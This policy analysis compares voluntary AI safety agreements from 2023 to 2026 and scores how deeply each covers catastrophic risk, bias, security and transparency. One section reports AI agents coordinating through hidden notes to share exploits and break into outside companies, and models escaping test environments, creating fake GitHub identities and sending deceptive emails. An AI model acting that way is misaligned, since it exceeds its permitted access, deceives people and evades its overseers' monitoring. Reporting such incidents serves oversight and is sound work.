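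The Act allowed the chairs to leave discrimination off the mandatory list, but probably didn't require it. In December they had quoted the same definition and still treated large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. One of their published criteria for the December list was whether major international texts, such as the Hiroshima code, recognised the risk. However, the chairs had warned that nothing in the second draft was final. The AI Office had also noted in that draft that "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for all companies, including those that never sign, and that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead.

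### The charge and the calendar

The dates of the meetings and drafts give a partial check on the claim that access to the chairs changed the text. The dates come from the AI Office's timeline and announcements, including the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) and *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

| Date | Event | Discrimination in the latest draft |
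|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | First provider workshop | No draft yet |
| 14 November | First draft | Mandatory |
| Week of 18 November | Working groups meet | Mandatory |
| 28 November | Written comments close | Mandatory |
| 19 December | Second draft | Mandatory |
| 13–17 January 2025 | Working groups meet; written comments close on 15 January | Mandatory |
| Week of 20 January | Provider workshops | Mandatory |
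| Week of 27 January | Chairs meet member states | Mandatory |
| 11 March | Third draft | Optional |
| Week of 17 March | Working groups meet | Optional |
| Week of 24 March | Fourth round of provider workshops | Optional |
| 30 March | Written comments close | Optional |
| 10 July | Final text | Must consider |

The timing of the meetings also shows that access was unequal. Providers talked to the chairs three weeks before the first draft appeared, although by then everyone had been able to answer the written consultation. They met the chairs again in January, after the deadline for written comments. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, the organisers were saying that only minor changes were possible.

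The timing is weaker evidence that the workshops caused the change on discrimination. Providers already had the chairs' attention in the first two rounds, and discrimination stayed on the mandatory list both times. Google and Microsoft sent member states the papers containing the identical wording, so their argument could have reached the chairs through governments rather than the workshops.

Between December and March, companies also published their Seoul frameworks, Meta announced that it would not sign the code, and Virkkunen promised after criticism from Meta and Google that the code would not create "any extra burden". Any of these could have influenced the chairs or the Commission. A letter from the US government's mission to the EU could not have influenced them on this point, because reports of it date from late April.

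The code's treatment of fundamental rights became stronger between March and the final text, after protests from civil society and members of the European Parliament. This also counts against the simplest version of the charge, that a few companies controlled the last months of drafting, as Nemitz and Oueslati feared. Companies with that control would have been expected to leave the treatment unchanged or weaken it. Corporate lobbying probably did affect the code, given the identical papers and the draft that followed them. But it may not have happened through the provider workshops, and the companies did not get everything they wanted.

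### The final chapters and their signatories

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Different groups of chairs wrote them, and companies can sign them separately. The transparency chapter is mostly a form for documenting a model in one place. The transparency and copyright chapters help companies meet the duties in Article 53, which apply to most general-purpose models.

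The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It has ten commitments, down from 16 in the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Before releasing a model, a company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable under criteria written down in advance. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

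| Risk group | Depth | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 3 | Companies set risk levels in advance and need to find the risk acceptable before they proceed |
| Bias and discrimination | 2 | Companies must consider discrimination but may decide that it isn't systemic |
| Security | 3 | The chapter defines the attackers that the safeguards must withstand |
| Transparency | 3 | The AI Office receives documents and incident reports by fixed deadlines; the duty to publish is much weaker |

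The scores for catastrophic risk and security are at least as high as those for any earlier text. But as in Seoul, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The score for bias is no higher than for the White House commitments or the Hiroshima code, even though civil-rights groups played a far larger part in the EU process. Those groups gained one concrete rule outside the list of risks. A company must report to the AI Office within 15 days if it finds or reasonably suspects that its model has led to a breach of EU law on fundamental rights.

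According to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* (2025), Google and Meta had not decided whether to sign a day after the code's publication, and OpenAI was still studying the text. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral committed to signing by the end of July, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, approved the code in August, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025).

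Meta refused to sign any of the chapters. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and announced in February that it would not sign, five months before a final text existed. Its refusal is therefore poor evidence about the final code, but it does show the limits of bargaining for signatures. The civil-society letter had expressed fear that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to dilute the code so that more companies would sign. Meta, which objected most loudly, stayed out anyway.

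Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, signed the EU code. The code requires any signatory with a systemic-risk model to have a framework, but mainly for the AI Office, so a company could comply without publishing one.

### Copyright holders and the copyright chapter

The EU code has a whole chapter on copyright, while the earlier texts at most encourage respect for other people's copyright. Article 53 already required a copyright policy, and the AI Office had assigned the topic to a working group before any authors' association had applied to take part. Copyright holders' participation could therefore affect only what the chapter demanded, not whether the code covered copyright.

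The copyright demands on companies grew at first. The first draft encouraged companies to give copyright holders a point of contact and a way to complain. Under the second draft, all companies would commit to the point of contact, and all but the smaller ones would also commit to a complaints procedure. The second draft had eleven copyright measures, including a commitment to prohibit infringing uses of a model.

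The copyright measures then became weaker. Google and Microsoft argued in their lobby papers that some of them would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the third draft no longer required companies to check third-party datasets for copyright compliance, but only to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The draft also replaced the ban on infringing uses with a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. An insider from a non-profit said that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

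The final copyright chapter has five measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). One requires companies to identify and respect copyright holders' opt-outs when they collect data from the web. This helps authors less if their books are already in a training set. Nina George of the European Writers' Council, which took part in the plenary, had asked for a list of every copyrighted title used in training, because without one authors can't tell whether a company has ignored their opt-out.

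The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Copyright holders did have less access to the chairs than model providers did, but they also faced companies with a central commercial interest in training data. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made none of the copyright promises, though the Act still requires it to have a copyright policy.

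## The agreements of 2026 in Washington, New Delhi and Paris

Governments and AI companies made five voluntary agreements in 2026, on subjects ranging from electricity bills to biological weapons. The best-known American one took about a week, and its main author was Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. By comparison, the EU's experts took more than nine months to write their code, with comments from nearly a thousand people.

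### New Delhi and the electricity pledge

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which companies endorsed at India's AI summit in February, appear to cover two subjects: data on how people use AI, and tests of how well models work in different languages.

Neither subject has much to do with weapons, loss of control or the theft of models. Usage data is a form of transparency, but it describes customers rather than the model. If a company reported what share of its Indian users ask for help with programming, the figure would help officials plan training schemes, but it would not show whether the model can help with a cyberattack. Testing in more languages can reveal some bias, because a model that gives good medical advice in English and poor advice in Tamil treats Tamil speakers worse. But it would not reveal whether the model marks down job applicants because of their religion.

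Governments at the summit adopted a separate text, the New Delhi Declaration. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, contrasted it with the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which focused heavily on safety. The New Delhi text stresses security and "industry-led voluntary measures", wording that MeriTalk found close to the Trump administration's positions. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the summit he favoured regulating AI sector by sector.

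On 4 March President Trump convened technology executives at the White House to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised to cover the energy needs of their AI data centres without shifting the cost to consumers. A week earlier, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Summons Amazon, Google, Meta to Sign Power-Cost Pledge* (2026) had named the same seven companies as invited or expected and noted that the promises would not be legally binding. Trump said that data centres "need some PR help", according to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*.

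The pledge covers none of the four groups of risk, and nobody presented it as a safety agreement. It does show which companies the White House could bring to a signing in March, a list that had changed by September.

### The June order

Trump's next agreement with the companies began with an executive order that some of them had opposed. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that in May, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, played a key role in lobbying the president not to sign an order on AI. Trump signed one on 2 June, eleven days after that report.

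Meanwhile, OpenAI was promoting its own plan for federal rules on frontier AI. That week it published a blueprint, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

The order gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which the government could examine powerful models before their release. Its wording rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order itself and press reports on the framework suggest that a review works roughly like this:

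1. A developer approaches the government to find out whether a model under development is covered. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified process for measuring the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly want a version close to launch, not an early one.
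3. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who had access.
4. "Trusted partners", whose names are not public, also get early access.

The threshold for coverage is classified too. Officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios, so a company could spend months developing a model without knowing whether the scheme covers it.

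The order also called for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure while the government has a company's model. These rules protect the developer from leaks by the reviewers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which would have the most to lose from a leak, commented on the draft framework. Their comments are not public, and the order had already listed these protections, so the protections are poor evidence of what the companies obtained.

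On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with a group that included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

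Accounts differ on how widely the administration consulted. The official told Axios that the administration was engaging with "many more" partners than the three companies that had commented. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended. Both could be true if officials spoke to the others separately, but a company briefed after 3 August was told about a finished text.

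The framework can't receive a depth score because the score depends on wording that the public has not seen. Cyberattack is the only danger that the order ties to a measurement. To fall under the framework, models must reportedly also pose a "national security risk", which could include help with biological weapons, but Nolan's source said that neither this term nor "state-of-the-art" had a clear definition. Nothing reported about the framework concerns bias, and its transparency consists only of companies disclosing information to the government.

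### Objections to an unpublished framework

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

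The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework itself, so observers had expected to see it. "Just because things are unclassified", a White House official told Axios in response, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the exact test could train a model to fall just short of it, and a hostile government could learn which abilities American agencies worry about. But this doesn't justify withholding the rest, because officials could publish the steps of a review, the categories of trusted partner and the rules on confidentiality without revealing any test questions.

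Smaller companies and those that release their models' weights objected on commercial grounds. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Nolan found opposite views of how this exclusion affects open-weight developers. They avoid a 30-day review, which could help them catch up with the leaders, but customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights were also unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

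The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry the US government most, though a voluntary American scheme would probably never have reached them. The line between open and closed models does matter for American companies, and the firms known to have commented on the draft mostly sell closed ones. This is consistent with the suspicion that the leading companies shaped the scope to suit themselves, but equally consistent with the practical explanation that a review before release makes more sense for a model its developer can still withdraw or repair afterwards.

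Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, had nearly the opposite complaint from McGuire's. He expected the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach, and called it a de facto licensing regime. The order's wording contradicts him, but his argument gained some weight in June, when the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls. It then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company might not feel free to decline a review.

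Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, objected to the choice of agency, arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The choice also affects which risks are covered. An intelligence agency that measures cyber capabilities is likely to find cyber risks, and nobody at the National Security Agency is responsible for checking whether a model discriminates against tenants.

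### Models that broke into other companies

While officials were writing the framework, several companies learned that their models had attacked outsiders. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two OpenAI researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, later traced the break-in to early May. AI agents working on tests of an unreleased model had struggled to complete their security tasks under the normal restrictions and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

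Anthropic then confirmed three break-ins by its Claude models. By September it had reported four cases in which models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In early August Meta became the third. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model gained access to the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, found a weakness in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. Irregular, the outside firm whose misconfiguration had given the model internet access, stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. The distinction matters for assigning blame.

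The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had a related problem in its July tests, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the maintainers of real projects. Nolan reported that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, and that it attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours.

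These disclosures could well explain what six companies promised in September, but they can't explain why the June order focuses on cyber capability, since Trump signed it before OpenAI confirmed the first break-in.

By then the administration was under pressure over both the break-ins and new data centres. Communities across the country were resisting the data centres, which worried Republicans before the November midterm elections, according to *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report reprinted in The Jerusalem Post. Some executives were also asking for slower development, the most outspoken being Dario Amodei of Anthropic. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

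### Zuckerberg's draft

The next day Trump gave a White House lunch for technology executives. Afterwards he published a one-page agreement with a page of signatures. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That same day, Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump signed the agreement, along with Zuckerberg, Amodei, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, Elon Musk for xAI, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

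The drafting of the accord is better documented than the drafting of any other agreement between American officials and AI companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that the idea came from a conversation at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at the dinner. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and sent a draft to the other executives before the lunch, while Huang gathered support.

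Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta declined to comment to Politico.

In public, Zuckerberg shared the credit, telling reporters that the company leaders had drafted a list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The two versions are compatible if Zuckerberg wrote the first draft and the others commented on it. In either case, the companies wrote the draft with the government's help, whereas Bruce Reed's office had assembled the 2023 text with help from the companies. None of these reports mentions a civil-society group seeing the draft.

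Zuckerberg, who had lobbied against an executive order four months earlier, described the accord as "a start" and as something "the whole industry could come to". It could also be read as a continuation of that lobbying, a way to offer audits before anyone imposed them. On the morning of the lunch, Trump, who hosted it, promised never to stifle the technology's growth and rejected calls for "guardrails", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Both men would have had to accept any mandatory restriction in the text.

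### Four layers of control

The accord asks each company to set up four layers of controls and audits. The fullest public account of its wording is *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI.

- **Controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
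- **An internal team.** A separate group of staff checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes the same check from outside.
- **The board.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a company's software is meant to alert staff whenever a model under test contacts an outside network. The internal team might discover that the alert fails for one type of connection. If the team missed the fault, the auditor might catch it, and the board committee would then have to make sure the company fixed it.

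This structure resembles financial auditing, and it addresses a weakness in earlier texts, which mostly left companies to judge their own safeguards. But financial auditors check accounts against rules that somebody else wrote. Under the accord, auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a company with weak controls would pass if they worked as designed.

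The accord has no stopping condition. In the example, the company would have to repair the alert but could continue to train or release the model in the meantime. OpenAI had halted a rollout the day before, so at least one signatory was willing to stop in practice. The accord also omits Amodei's main request, a slower pace. After the lunch, he said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

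On the depth scale, the accord scores 2 for catastrophic risk, because it requires monitoring and audits but sets no test of success beyond the company's own. It scores 0 for bias, security and transparency. The clause on hacking covers attacks by a model rather than attacks on it, so it does not count towards security. On transparency, the text describes the layers as a way to give the public confidence, but the auditors report to the board, and no clause requires the company to publish their findings or send them to the government. The White House commitments of 2023 scored 2 for all four groups of risk.

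Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form, or had promised to. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

### How much the incidents explain

The clause on hacking is the best evidence that recent events shaped the accord. The 2023 texts called for companies to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, while the accord calls for them to ensure that their models don't break into systems on their own. Three of the six signatories had just admitted that their models had done so, and Mascellino explicitly made this connection. The accord's emphasis on whether monitoring and detection work also fits the events of that summer, when both had failed.

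The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, which none of the incidents involved. These threats appear in nearly every earlier agreement on frontier models and may have carried over. The accord also lacks some provisions that the incidents would obviously call for. Its clause on unintended access to systems covers the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, but it hardly covers the fake identities and deceptive emails in the British tests, which worked on people rather than computers.

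The third layer, outside evaluation, is an odd remedy for one of the cases, because Meta's model got onto the internet through an outside evaluator's mistake. Anthropic had disclosed the same kind of misconfiguration the week before. More outside evaluation means more firms running more test environments, any of which can be misconfigured. This risk does not rule out using auditors, but the accord does not mention how companies should contain a model during the tests it encourages.

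The second layer, an internal team with its own route to the board, might have helped at OpenAI because it would have been harder to ignore. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the lunch that the company had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. The report came too late to influence the draft, but the people at OpenAI who commented on the draft may already have known about those concerns.

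Both the recent incidents and the negotiating parties seem necessary to explain what the accord covers. The break-ins made some promise on hacking hard to avoid, and Zuckerberg, the other executives and the officials settled on audits as its form. Recent events had also created pressure to address data centres, but someone chose to leave them out. Trump said that the executives had agreed to reduce energy costs or give more money to local schools, yet the one-page accord contains nothing on either.

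### The executives who did not sign

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. The two White House texts of 2026 therefore share only some signatories.

| Company | Electricity pledge, March | Accord, September |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Attended the lunch but did not sign |
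| Oracle | Signed | Did not sign |
| Anthropic, Nvidia | Did not sign | Signed |

Neither company appears to have explained its decision in public. Nvidia, best known for its chips, signed the accord, so the accord's focus on companies that train and deploy frontier models can't fully explain the decision. A general dislike of voluntary promises is also a weak explanation, because Amazon and Microsoft had signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and Microsoft signed another safety text in Paris six weeks later.

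The short timetable may have kept some companies from signing. Lawyers and directors normally need to review a promise to create an independent board committee and admit an outside auditor, and the draft had circulated for a few days at most. Some companies may also have been reluctant to join a rival's initiative. In either case, the list of signatories would reflect the process more than the companies' views on the risks.

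Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, also attended the lunch but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) emphasized in its headline that not every CEO who attended signed.

### Reactions and the December deadlines

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and warned that the consequences of break-ins would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

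Others were more favourable. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at Jia's university, thought the accord's intention balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considered the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but found it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

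At the lunch, Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The administration later set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early December the task force met the six signatories, and the White House published a set of deadlines. SpaceX, Musk's company, appears in place of xAI, which had become part of it. The deadlines below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

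| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

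The dates make the accord easier to check. In January 2027 anyone can ask whether Nvidia has an auditor, and a company that refuses to answer will look bad. The roadmap also adds the first duty to announce something, which raises the transparency score from 0 to 2.

The score for catastrophic risk stays at 2 because meeting a deadline doesn't show that a company's models are safe. The companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no standards to audit against. Audits have no completion deadline. The last item is only an aim, and a single committee meeting could satisfy it.

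The task force did not use the occasion to widen the list of risks. All five items carry out or schedule what Zuckerberg's draft had already proposed. The officials added a calendar, a modest but useful change because the September text had no dates.

### The Paris Call

The last agreement of the year was the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which President Macron launched on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's report on the launch.

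The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The testing promise is much looser than the EU code's rule, because a company can skip any test it judges unnecessary.

Alerts could be more useful, because the method an agent uses to break into one company's systems may work against other companies, and a prompt warning would give them time to fix the weakness. The subject was getting wide attention after the summer's disclosures, and the United States and China had agreed in September to set up their own channel for handling AI incidents. But the timing is weaker evidence here than for the Washington accord, because the French drafters could have taken the idea from the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code or the EU code.

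The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc reported that a safety group had criticized it as weak. The Call builds on the Seoul commitments but does not repeat their stopping condition. Outside testing and alerts count loosely as required actions, so the Call could score 2 on both catastrophic risk and transparency, but it is unlikely to score higher.

Google and Meta signed Trump's text in Washington but not Macron's in Paris six weeks later. They had agreed in Washington to let outside auditors examine their controls, so an objection in principle to outside scrutiny does not explain why they didn't sign in Paris. Microsoft signed only Macron's text, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

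## Whether the parties predict the coverage

Seven of the agreements have enough published wording to score on all four groups of risk. They include Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, which the government published in September 2023 after consulting companies, academics and civil-society groups. Depth scores again run from 0 (absent) to 3 (most demanding).

| Agreement | Convener | Drafter | Consulted parties | Signatories | Catastrophic risk | Bias | Security | Transparency |
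|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | White House | Bruce Reed's office, with companies | 20 governments | 7 companies, later 16 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Canadian code, September 2023 | Canadian government | Canadian government | 92 companies, academics, non-profits and others | 14 organisations, later more than 30 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 | G7 governments and the EU | Public survey on the principles only | None, but organisations may endorse it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
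| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Britain and South Korea | Not public | Not public | 16 companies, later 20 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Seoul business pledge, May 2024 | South Korea | Not public | Not public | 14 companies, later 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| EU code, July 2025 | European Commission | 13 independent experts | About 1,000 participants | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Washington accord, September 2026 | White House | Mark Zuckerberg, with executives and officials | None reported | 6 companies and President Trump | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0, then 2 |

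The table omits four agreements from 2026. The White House has not published its testing framework. The electricity pledge and the New Delhi commitments mostly concern other subjects. The Paris Call's reported promises on outside testing and incident alerts are too general to score for bias or security.

Civil-society groups could comment on drafts of the Canadian code, the EU code and, through the European Commission's survey, the principles behind the Hiroshima code. All three texts score 2 for bias, but so do the 2023 White House commitments, which no civil-society group is known to have seen in draft.

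Who drafted each text fits the bias scores slightly better. Officials or independent experts wrote or assembled four of the texts, and all four require some action on bias. Zuckerberg drafted the accord, which does not mention bias. Whether this pattern holds depends on who drafted the two Seoul texts, which nobody has said publicly. The pattern fails if British and Korean officials drafted them.

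### Scores that could move

Some of the scores are debatable, and a few of them matter a good deal.

| Score | Reason | Effect of moving it by one point |
|---|---|---|
| White House 2023, bias: 2 | Bias is on the list of hazards to test for, though only as an example of a societal risk | At 1, the Hiroshima code should probably fall too, because it repeats the list with a weaker verb. Only the Canadian and EU codes would then require action on bias |
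| Canada, catastrophic risk: 1 | The code mentions malicious use and deception on a large scale, but no weapons or loss of control | At 2, Canada and the White House would have identical scores |
| Seoul commitments, catastrophic risk: 3 | The text has a stopping condition, though each company sets its own threshold | At 2, the narrow choice of subject would no longer seem to have produced a more demanding text |
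| Seoul pledge, catastrophic risk: 1 | The pledge cites the Seoul commitments and promises risk assessment in general | No conclusion changes |
| EU code, bias: 2 | Companies must consider discrimination but may decide that it isn't systemic | At 3, the text with the most civil-society participation would also be the most demanding on bias. At 1, it would be weaker than the White House text |
| Accord, transparency: 0 | The September text requires no publication; the December deadlines added a public roadmap | At 1, the September text would still have the lowest transparency score |

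The score of 2 for catastrophic risk in the 2023 White House commitments is probably right. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) compared those commitments with risk-management methods from cybersecurity. They found that the commitments lacked, among other things, "pre-deployment review mechanisms tied to risk assessment results", which is roughly what a score of 3 would require.

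The scale is also coarse. The White House commitments cover bias in seven words within a list of hazards, while Canada's code gives fairness its own heading, yet both score 2. Comparing the texts in pairs shows such differences.

### Four companies under three hosts

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023, the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and the Washington accord in September 2026, but the three texts differ in how they cover risks. For bias, the White House commitments score 2 and the other two texts score 0. For catastrophic risk, the Seoul commitments score 3 and the other two score 2. For security, the White House and Seoul commitments score 2 and the Washington accord scores 0.

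If these companies' interests determined coverage and were stable, the scores should have been stable too. So the simplest version of the first explanation, that the parties protect their interests, does not work. The Seoul stopping condition is further evidence against it, because only companies and host governments are known to have worked on that text.

A more careful version of the claim is that the leading companies may have accepted each year roughly what suited them at the time. They had published similar policies by the time of the Seoul summit and had loosened them before the accord, which has no stopping condition. The claim is plausible for catastrophic risk, because these policies are separate evidence of what the companies wanted. There is no comparable evidence that they lost interest in a clause on bias between July 2023 and May 2024.

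The host's agenda explains Seoul better, because the British government had already said before Bletchley that it would leave bias to other processes.

The parties predict the accord's coverage less well. The White House hosted both Washington texts, yet coverage of bias fell from 2 to 0. Trump's agenda differed from Biden's, but Trump's office did not write the first draft. His rejection of "guardrails" is consistent with the accord's lack of a stopping condition. Applying the same explanation to the missing clause on bias would be a guess, because Zuckerberg may never have thought of including one.

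No statute required any of the three texts. Copying does not explain the cuts that the Seoul drafters made or the accord's four layers of control, which have no precedent in the two earlier texts.

The dates complicate this, because governments and companies might have lost interest in bias as models became more capable, regardless of who was hosting. The EU code is evidence against a general decline in interest, since it appeared between the Seoul commitments and the accord and scores 2. But the EU's experts worked under a law that protects fundamental rights, so their code is weak evidence of what a summit host would have wanted in 2025.

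### Washington and Ottawa in the summer of 2023

Canada's code appeared ten weeks after the White House commitments, and its drafters knew about them. The two differed mainly in procedure, since the White House worked with seven companies while the Canadian government consulted a much wider group on a draft.

The consultation began on 4 August, but the public learned of it only because the government accidentally posted a note on its website, according to VentureBeat's *Canadian government seeks input on voluntary code of practice for generative AI*. Officials said they were consulting dozens of experts and had no "open link to share". Haggart and Tusikov (2023), critics of Canada's record on public consultation, argued that a short, unpublicised consultation in midsummer was almost certain to reach only well-funded industry groups.

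Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry in charge, later described the consultation as open to the public. Its *What We Heard* records seven roundtables, 24 written submissions and feedback from 92 groups and individuals. More than half of the listed participants are companies, business associations or law firms, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and several banks. The rest include academics, research institutes, arts organisations and two groups concerned with AI safety. Haggart and Tusikov were therefore too pessimistic about who would take part, though industry had the largest share.

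The Canadian government's draft, *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023), already covered fairness, transparency and cybersecurity. The final text, ISED's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023), followed on 27 September, less than two weeks after the consultation closed. Comparing the two texts with the participants' requests suggests what the consultation changed.

| Subject | Draft, August | What some participants wanted | Final code, September |
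|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Avoid low-quality and non-representative datasets | Clearer words than "avoid" and "non-representative" | Assess and curate datasets to "manage data quality and potential biases" |
| Biased output | Assess and reduce it, for example by fine-tuning | No reliance on fine-tuning, which can increase bias; checks throughout a system's life | "Diverse testing methods" and measures against bias before release, with no mention of fine-tuning |
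| Audits | Internal and external, before and after a system goes into operation | Relief for small firms and low-risk systems | Third-party audits before release, only for systems open to the public |
| Openness about training | Explain how the system was developed and where the data came from | Details for vetted researchers; others feared lawsuits and loss of intellectual property | Describe the types of training data, only for systems open to the public |
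| Systems covered | Generative AI | Frontier systems only, or high-impact uses only | General-purpose generative AI, with extra measures for systems open to the public |
| Copyright | None | Add it; others preferred to rely on existing law | None |

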